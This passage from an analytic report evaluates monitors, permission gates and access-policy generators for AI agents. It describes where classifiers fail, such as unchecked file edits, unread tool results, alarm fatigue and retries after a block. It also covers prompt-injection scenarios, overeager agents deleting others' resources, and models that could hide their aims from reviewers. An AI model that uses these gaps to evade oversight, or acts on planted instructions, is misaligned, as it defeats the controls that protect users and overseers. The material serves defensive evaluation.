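Even a perfect second stage can't catch the five dangerous actions that the first stage missed, because it never receives them. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's filters for dangerous chatbot conversations. Their first stage can have a high false positive rate because a flag there leads only to a closer check. About 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage.

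The independence assumption can easily fail, because two checks that use the same language model with different prompts tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. If the second stage repeats every mistake of the first, precision stays at 0.2%. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs from the first in more than its prompt, such as a model from another provider or a rule that checks different evidence.

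A weak second stage can also dismiss attacks that the first stage caught. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a monitor on 10,007 shell commands. Its classifier caught every malicious command but flagged 16.35% of harmless ones. Adding a small language model as judge cut the false positive rate to 4.45% without losing any detections. But the judge examined 63.2% of all commands, and the average delay rose from 4 to 764 milliseconds. A smaller judge cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged.

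### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a cascade of this kind as a service for agents on its own cloud platform. It entered private preview in September 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the logs for outliers.
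2. A language model examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it.
3. A more detailed analysis covers individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. The number of calls doesn't show whether the user is an employee doing a stocktake or someone copying the catalogue for a competitor. The text of the session might, which is the reason for the second layer. But if a thief took 100 items a day, the activity might never look unusual enough to reach that layer.

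The service reads logs after the agent has acted, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop a harmful step. One of its detectors runs about two minutes behind the conversation. Google has a separate feature in which a model judges each tool call against the company's rules and can block it before it runs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reported the feature's preview release in November.

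Google Cloud's overview gives no accuracy figures for the service. Google did release results for one part, the Token Misuse detector, which looks for agents that run up costs by producing useless text. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google tested the detector on simulated reviews of legal documents. Adding it raised the share of wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. These results are little evidence of how well the service detects hijacked agents. They also don't include an overall false positive rate, so a customer can't work out how many alarms to expect.

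### Rules first, then a language model

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a cascade that acts before the agent does. Its first stage is a set of rules that check for single actions, such as a shell command that matches a pattern, or for sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule fires, a language model reads the recent trace and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious label or three suspicious ones stop the agent.

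The same language model also rewrote the rules and its own auditing instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks, with 81 dangerous runs and 68 harmless ones:

| | Dangerous runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Model audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
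| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Original rules, then model | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The tuned cascade needed 71% fewer audits than auditing everything and halved the false positive rate to 5.9%, though that was a drop from eight wrongly flagged runs to four. On a separate validation set its false positive rate was 24.2%, so 5.9% is not a safe figure for planning. Even at 5.9%, only about 11% of alarms would be real if 1% of sessions were dangerous.

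The model caught ten dangerous runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive step. Two of those steps were browser clicks, which the logs recorded by element number, so no rule could match on what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model audited the relevant actions but underestimated their danger.

Some of the detections are also doubtful. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter sometimes blocked traces with harmful content. Zhang and colleagues counted each blocked trace as an alarm, and 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections came only from these blocks. Without them, recall could fall to 55.6%. In one case, a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" triggered the filter, and removing that word ended the block.

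The tuning process accepted a new set of rules if recall minus the false positive rate, minus a small penalty for cost, went up. This gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one point of false positive rate, a weakness that matters more when attacks are rare. In the company's million actions, one point of recall is one dangerous action, while one point of false positive rate is about 10,000 false alarms.

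### What an alarm should trigger

A precision of 2% may be acceptable if a false alarm costs little. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss a response prevents, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). For the forged Northgate invoice, *L* is €1,840. The costs below are illustrative, and the last column assumes the response prevents the whole loss.

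| Response | Effect on the forged payment | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | None, but investigators have a record | Almost nothing | Not applicable |
| Warn the user | Goes through unless the user acts in time | €0.50 | 0.03% |
| Make the agent retry | The agent may reconsider or try again | €0.20 | 0.01% |
| Ask a person | Waits for approval | €2 | 0.1% |
| Block the action | Does not run | €20 | 1.1% |
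| Stop the session | Does not run, and all other work ends | €100 | 5.2% |

At 2% precision, blocking would be worthwhile but stopping the session would not. A company can therefore set several thresholds, so that a moderate score triggers a question and only a very high score ends the session.

The average can be misleading when comparing thresholds, though. Asking a person about every alarm from the more sensitive detector would roughly break even overall. But compared with using the first detector, this would prevent about €19,000 more in losses and cost about €162,000 more in questions. The company should lower a threshold only if the extra attacks caught justify the extra alarms.

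Retries can spoil good work. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied alarms that made a model reconsider a step in a reasoning problem. In some settings, accuracy improved even if more than 70% of the alarms were wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 56% to 59% of the alarms had to be right for accuracy to improve, because reconsidering often ruined solutions that had been correct so far. In an agent, a retry also gives a hijacked model another chance to find a way past the detector.

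Asking a person adds a final stage to the cascade, and the recall of that stage depends on the precision of the earlier ones. If a reviewer who sees 49 harmless payments for every forged one grows careless and recognises only half of the forgeries, overall recall falls from 83% to about 42%. The €2 in the table does not account for this loss of attention.

### Signs of a badly set threshold

Since nearly all actions are harmless, the share of actions that trigger an alarm is almost the same as the false positive rate. A company can monitor this share without labelling anything. If the company expected 0.4% and the detector flags 2%, the most likely explanation is a new tool or a new kind of work, although a wave of attacks is also possible.

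Too many alarms also change how people behave:

- **Unread queues.** Alarms arrive faster than reviewers close them, or reviewers close them within seconds and in batches.
- **Muted alerts.** Someone silences a whole category, such as payments to new accounts. Recall for that category drops to zero, while the detector's test results stay the same.
- **Protection switched off.** If agents with a fifth of the dangerous actions run without the detector, a recall of 83% becomes 66% across the company.

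Lecture notes from the University of Texas, *Intrusion Detection*, also warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson cites old advice for getting past burglar alarms by breaking in during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and respond less carefully.

A detector that never raises an alarm may also have a bad threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested warnings of agent failure with a budget of 10% false alarms, and 25 of its 48 test runs produced no alerts. The monitors sorted sessions into a few risk levels, and so many successful sessions reached the highest level that flagging that level would have exceeded the budget, which left only thresholds that flagged nothing. A dashboard would show zero alarms both in this case and in a month without attacks.

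## Letting a classifier approve or block each action

Unlike a scanner that reads logs, a permission gate can stop a harmful action before it runs, but its false alarms also stop legitimate work. The two best-documented gates are in coding agents: auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. Both use a language model to decide whether to allow an action. Auto mode's model checks most shell commands but reads only a small part of the session. Auto-review's model reads more of it but checks only requests to leave a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach.

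### Which actions auto mode checks

Auto mode began as a research preview on a single plan, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions and for the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Reading or searching files changes nothing, so these calls run at once. So do calls that match an allow-rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because almost any command could then skip the classifier.
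2. **File edits inside the project.** These also run without a check. Anthropic reasons that programmers can review them later in version control, the software that records every change to a project.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools, edits outside the project and requests to start a helper agent all go to the classifier.

Narrow allow-rules stay in force, so a rule that permits one test command may still let through a harmful option that its author did not foresee. Anthropic documents a setting that suspends all allow-rules for shell commands. With this setting on, the classifier checks nearly every shell command, and each check adds a delay.

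### How the classifier decides

The version that Anthropic described in March 2026 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had two stages. In the first, the model answered yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. Most actions passed this stage and ran. If the first stage flagged an action, the same model received the same text with a different final instruction, reasoned step by step and decided whether to block it. The second stage could reuse most of the first stage's computation because the text was almost identical.

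The classifier's policy consists of rules in ordinary English, in four levels of precedence:

- **Hard denies** come first. The built-in one forbids sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. No exception or user request can lift it inside auto mode, so a user who wants to do this has to switch modes or run the command personally.
- **Soft denies** cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project.
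- **Exceptions** lift a soft denial for routine cases, such as installing a software package that the project already lists.
- **An explicit request** also lifts a soft denial, but only if the user described the exact action. "Force-push this branch" is enough, and "clean up the repo" is not.

The classifier should judge what an action does, regardless of how the agent carries it out. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. The classifier reads user requests conservatively because of cases in Anthropic's incident log. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent trying to share a script for debugging prepared to post it on a public website.

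A hard deny outranks every other rule, but it is still a written instruction that a language model has to apply, and the model may fail to recognise a leak. Claude Code also supports deny rules that match the text of a tool call before the classifier runs, and these block a matching call whatever the model concludes. But Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning "git push" misses the same command with an extra option between the two words.

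### What the classifier may read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes everything else the agent wrote, along with all tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's words so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent that wants to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it, and a classifier that read this might allow the deletion. Anthropic removes the tool results because injections arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send its passwords to a website, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send them and that the user never asked for this.

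When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it got worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because longer transcripts are harder to read. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The agent still reads hostile text, so a separate probe scans each tool result first and adds a warning for the agent if the content looks like an injection. A successful attack must get past the probe, hijack the agent and then produce a tool call that appears safe and authorised to a classifier that has not read the attack.

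A classifier that doesn't see results can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list or made it up. The same problem arises when an agent writes a command that deletes whatever folder a variable refers to, and the variable's value appeared only in earlier output. Anthropic now has the classifier block such commands until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

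Anthropic has also restored some of the context the classifier was missing. According to its August 2026 account, the classifier's input now indicates whether a push would go to a public or private project and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Software can supply these facts without passing on any of the hostile text.

If a user says "don't push", the classifier treats that as a boundary and blocks matching actions, but it finds the boundary by rereading the transcript at each check. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the transcript and remove the message, and the boundary is then lost. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any boundary that must hold.

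### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, it lets the session continue and returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Anthropic calls this approach deny-and-continue. After a false positive, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, but a hijacked agent also gets to try again after being blocked.

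Helper agents need extra checks because a helper receives its instructions from the main agent in the place where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorised within the helper's context. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's request is still visible. It reviews the helper's actions again at the end, in case a prompt injection hijacked the helper.

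### How Auto-review works

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. It can edit files in the project folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. In manual mode, a person must approve any action that needs more than this. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent takes over that job:

1. The main agent asks to cross the boundary, for example to reach a website or edit a file elsewhere on the computer.
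2. The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, which includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their results. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning.
3. The reviewer may look up missing facts with read-only checks, although it rarely does.
4. It approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
5. After a denial, the main agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

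A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action that was denied. The reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain the reason for a separate reviewer. Training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval step as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer has no task to finish.

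In an example of the workload inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After these denials, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The sandbox therefore provides most of the protection, and its limits hold however persuasive an injection is. But the reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can delete the wrong files in its own project folder without approval.

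### The forged invoice at each gate

Suppose both products guarded the office agent, and the thief's copy of the Northgate invoice gave an account ending in 9026 instead of 4471. Auto mode's classifier would receive the request to pay Northgate, the database query and the payment to 9026. It would not receive 4471, because that number came back as a tool result. A genuine payment would look the same apart from the digits, so the classifier would have no basis for telling the two apart. It might block both, since the user named neither account, or allow both. The probe would probably not help either, because a wrong number on an invoice is not an instruction.

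If the company had set the payment tool to require approval, Auto-review's reviewer would see both numbers and could notice that they differ. But the information that would expose the fraud comes through the thief's email, which could also contain a hidden message targeting both the reviewer and the agent.

### What the developers measured first

Both companies ran their first tests themselves, largely on their own staff's sessions or on synthetic attacks.

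| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% caught |
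| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections, three attack types | 99.3% caught |

Anthropic's first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives, but it also let through roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

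OpenAI's 99.1% figure measures convenience more than accuracy. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and users often approve by habit. If a tired user approved a dangerous request and the reviewer did too, the test would count it as agreement.

OpenAI's 90.3% for Auto-review can't be compared directly with the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught, because the test cases came from different sources. OpenAI invented its cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones, while Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. OpenAI's figure for injections also depends on which categories are counted. It is 99.3% for running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data, but 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

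### Testers against the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

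| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a second check by people paying this much attention would add almost nothing. People who saw only a few difficult cases a day might do much better, but the study did not test that.

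Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even 17% is low, so most of the problem was there from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not hurt them, and programmers may take more care with their own files. Real users seem able to review when a decision warrants it, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests.

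The study measured only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Interpreting the 89% also requires a false positive rate. Anthropic gave no new one in August, and the 0.4% from March came from an earlier version of the classifier.

The denial rates in customer reports don't show how many blocks were correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the false positive rate from March, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would include at least one wrong block.

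Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

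### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the project. Apollo then tested the classifier again with attacks it had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

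Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks include the ones Anthropic had studied, so the improvement on the withheld set is better evidence that the changes generalise. Anthropic doesn't state who paid for Apollo's work.

Anthropic did commission and pay for the other test, which Trajectory Labs conducted. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and in every scenario a web page or other content contained an attack meant to hijack the agent. It had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and withheld them from Anthropic.

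| Agent | Without a gate | With its gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average | None succeeded |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% succeeded | 5.83% succeeded |

The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Auto-review had a much larger observed effect, cutting successful attacks by about 70%, even though Codex did worse overall. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is mainly between models.

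Several details also limit the comparison. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on browser tasks. The test also used Codex version 0.144.5, and *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed Auto-review's defaults for models with strong hacking skills in version 0.146.1 on 5 August. In OpenAI's own tests, which used different attacks and environments, 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

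Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could still compromise a machine running auto mode, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*.

### AmPermBench

The least favourable results for auto mode come from an independent test by university researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench to test requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target isn't. A cooperative user asks for ordinary maintenance, with no attacker involved, and the danger is that the agent does too much.

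The benchmark has four kinds of task: deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a project), cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting old stored files. For each task, Ji and colleagues varied three things:

- **How direct the request is**, in four steps from a command to a hint that something "could use attention".
- **How many items the wording could cover**, in four steps from one named item to a broad description that also matches things the user has no right to touch.
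- **How much is at stake**, with one low-risk and one high-risk setting.

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 requests. In one of them, the user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The correct target is job-dev-4812-a. The job list also contains job-dev-4812-s, which the agent must leave alone.

Ji and colleagues ran the requests in isolated environments with mock command-line tools, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorised, and Claude Opus judged every action against that rule. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed judgements would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

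| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 actions the classifier saw | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits it did not see | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The file edits made up 36.8% of all actions. They belong to the second tier, whose actions run without a check. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade the classifier.

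The simulated environment probably made this route more common than it would be elsewhere, because deleting a line from a text file would not usually cancel a job on a real cluster. But some companies control their servers through configuration files in a project folder, where an edit can have the same effect as a command once other software applies it.

The gap in coverage explains only some of the missed actions, since the classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it examined. Auto mode did worst when the agent deleted stored files, missing 78 of 84 unsafe actions, but it also missed 37 of 58 (64%) across the other three tasks.

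The classifier seemed to react more to the size of an action than to its target. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the wording was broadest. Deleting ten branches looks more suspicious than deleting one, even if that one belongs to someone else. Ji and colleagues treat this trend cautiously because the mix of tasks also changed and the pattern was weak within each task.

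Higher stakes made the classifier stricter but not much more accurate. In the high-risk setting, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It blocked 13 of 40 legitimate service actions, though some of those blocks were repeats because the agent retried blocked restarts one at a time.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent with no permission checks. It completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% under auto mode. All of auto mode's gain came from restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. The rates for branches and jobs did not change, and the rate for stored files fell from 21.9% to 18.8%.

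### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

A miss rate depends on which dangerous actions are tested. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so people had already noticed a problem. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, with names that might differ by a single letter. They describe their result as a stress test and say it is not directly comparable with the 17%.

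AmPermBench also repeatedly tests questions of ownership, which are hard to answer without seeing tool results. To know that job-dev-4812-s belongs to another person, for example, a classifier usually needs the job list, which is a tool result. Withholding tool results also protects the classifier from injections, but AmPermBench doesn't test that benefit. Both studies found the same underlying weakness in judging whether the user's permission covers a particular action.

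The share of dangerous actions that auto mode would miss at a company depends on what kinds of dangerous actions its agents take. If one in ten resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 23%. If the two kinds were equally common, it would miss about half. The miss rate would probably be closer to half for teams whose agents work on shared clusters, where different people's jobs run alongside each other.

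The April figures also describe an older product. Anthropic has since added default rules that address several of the benchmark's situations:

- From version 2.1.195, the classifier blocks changes to a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. It allows the agent to delete jobs that the agent itself created in the same session.
- From version 2.1.200, it blocks the deletion of a resource that holds data if the agent did not create it in that session and the user did not name it.

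These rules should help with the job and storage tasks, though the classifier still has to recognise the cases they cover. Auto mode still allows local file operations in the working folder by default, so the route through file edits may well remain open.

### The dispute over probabilistic gates

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he objects to relying on it. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also describes an attack he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, so a classifier has little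 basis for blocking it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misdirected the agent.

Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees". They add that a model deliberately hiding its aims could write requests that look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

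The argument for using a classifier is that people otherwise run agents with few checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks off, and many users who kept the checks had written allow-rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. After several users lost files to GPT-5.6, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that this happened most often in full access mode, without a sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The number of people who used that mode without losing files is unknown, so his statement doesn't give a rate of harm.

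A gate can also lead people to let agents do more. In the tester study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so dangerous attempts would have to rise nearly eightfold before auto mode let through as many as the testers did. The increase in work appears much smaller. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of changes, although the agent works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Vorwerck. But for a careful reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous actions, switching to auto mode, at Anthropic's 17% miss rate, would more than triple the number that get through, even with no extra work.

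Much of the disagreement is therefore about which user to compare the classifier with. The developers have the stronger argument about accidents for users who approve everything or check nothing. An overeager agent does not search for the classifier's weak points, so harm falls roughly in proportion to the miss rate.

Willison's concern is stronger when there is an attacker, who can test many versions of an injection in private and use only the one that works. A 7% miss rate measures how often Apollo's attacks succeeded, so it doesn't predict how often an attacker's best one will. Limits on what the agent can reach still hold against such an attack because they don't depend on a judge recognising it.

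Some of Anthropic's customers combine the two approaches. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and leave the rest to the classifier. Gusto sends traffic to external tools through a separate layer with its own restrictions, and one engineer there goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. The office agent could similarly keep its fixed rule on matching accounts and use a classifier for the many actions that nobody has written a rule for.

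## Generating access rules automatically

Writing fixed rules by hand for every tool and task, such as the office's check on account numbers, takes a lot of time and expertise. A policy tuner can write a first policy from the user's request, written requirements or traces of past behaviour. Ordinary code can then enforce the policy, so hostile text can't sway the check as it might sway a permission gate that reads that text. But a mistake in a rule affects every action the rule covers.

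| Source | Typical error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | A wrong guess about what the task needs | Blocked work if the rule is too narrow, nothing if it is too wide |
| Written requirements | A misreading of an unclear or incomplete sentence | Often nothing, because the policy passes its checks |
| Past behaviour | Rare needs left out, past excess kept | Blocked work for the rare needs, nothing for the excess |

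### Policies from the user's request

Conseca, a prototype from Google, writes a new policy for every request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe three steps:

1. A language model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and any context that the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted context includes email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files.
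2. For each tool function, the model writes whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why.
3. Ordinary code checks every proposed action against the policy. After a denial, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work email and answer anything urgent. The policy lets the agent send email from Alice to addresses at work.com if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything. The written reason for the sending rule limits recipients to users on a list, but the rule itself accepts any address at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on expert, possibly automated, reviewers to find such mismatches.

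The evaluation of Conseca covered 20 file and email tasks, each run five times. It also included a planted email with instructions for the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Inappropriate forwarding blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| No changes allowed | 0.0 | Yes |

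Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test used a single planted email and tasks that Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would stop real attacks. Some tasks failed because the policy denied steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it.

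Tsai and Bagdasarian name two fundamental limits. The first is that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. The second is that keeping untrusted text away from the model hides facts it may need. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the model has to write the policy without seeing the email.

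The request to pay Northgate's December invoice has the same problem. If the developer hasn't marked the supplier database as trusted, the model doesn't have the correct account number, which ends in 4471. It can either allow payments to any account, which lets the forged invoice through, or block the payment the user asked for.

Conseca also checks each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent could reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless.

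### A judge that estimates its own uncertainty

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose a system for tasks that no existing policy covers. It builds on task-based access control, which grants permissions for one task and withdraws them when it ends. The agent describes its goal, and a language-model judge writes a policy along with two numbers:

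- **Risk.** The company gives every tool a risk score. In the worked examples, a task's risk is the highest score among the tools it needs.
- **Uncertainty.** This is a number between 0 and 1. The system could estimate it by asking the judge several times and measuring how much the resulting policies differ.

If either number is above its threshold, a security officer has to approve the policy. Otherwise the system issues a temporary access token.

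In one example, an agent needs to isolate a hacked database and restore a backup. The firewall tool has a risk of 9.5 out of 10, and the uncertainty is 0.75. Both exceed their thresholds of 8 and 0.6, so the request goes to a person. In another example, an agent needs to count the day's new sales leads and post the number in a chat channel. The risk is 3 and the uncertainty is 0.1, so the system approves the policy automatically.

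The sales example also shows a weakness of using the highest score as the task's risk. Reading leads and posting messages may each be low-risk, but an agent that can do both could post the whole customer list, and the task's risk would still be 3.

Fleming and colleagues report no experiment. They warn that the judge may grant unnecessary write access or approve a flawed policy with high confidence. A malicious agent could also word its task description to obtain an overly broad policy. It is an open question whether the uncertainty estimates match the judge's real error rate. Querying the judge repeatedly would not reveal a mistake it makes every time.

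### Permissions calculated from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver instead of a language model to choose an agent's permissions. It starts from the agent's plan, which lists the tool calls the agent expects to make. Services such as Gmail already support OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without the password, and they group their functions into OAuth scopes that can each be permitted separately. The solver finds the least powerful set of scopes that covers the plan, and the user approves any that the agent doesn't yet have.

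Zhu and colleagues tested this on synthetic requests for ten real applications. Commercial language models that chose the permissions themselves found the best set in only 70% to 83% of cases, and open models did so in 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

The result is minimal only for the plan that the agent submits. If an injection has corrupted the plan, the user has to notice and reject it. Scopes are also coarse, so permission to send email may cover every recipient. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't directly prevent extra calls within an approved scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's best answer is unique.

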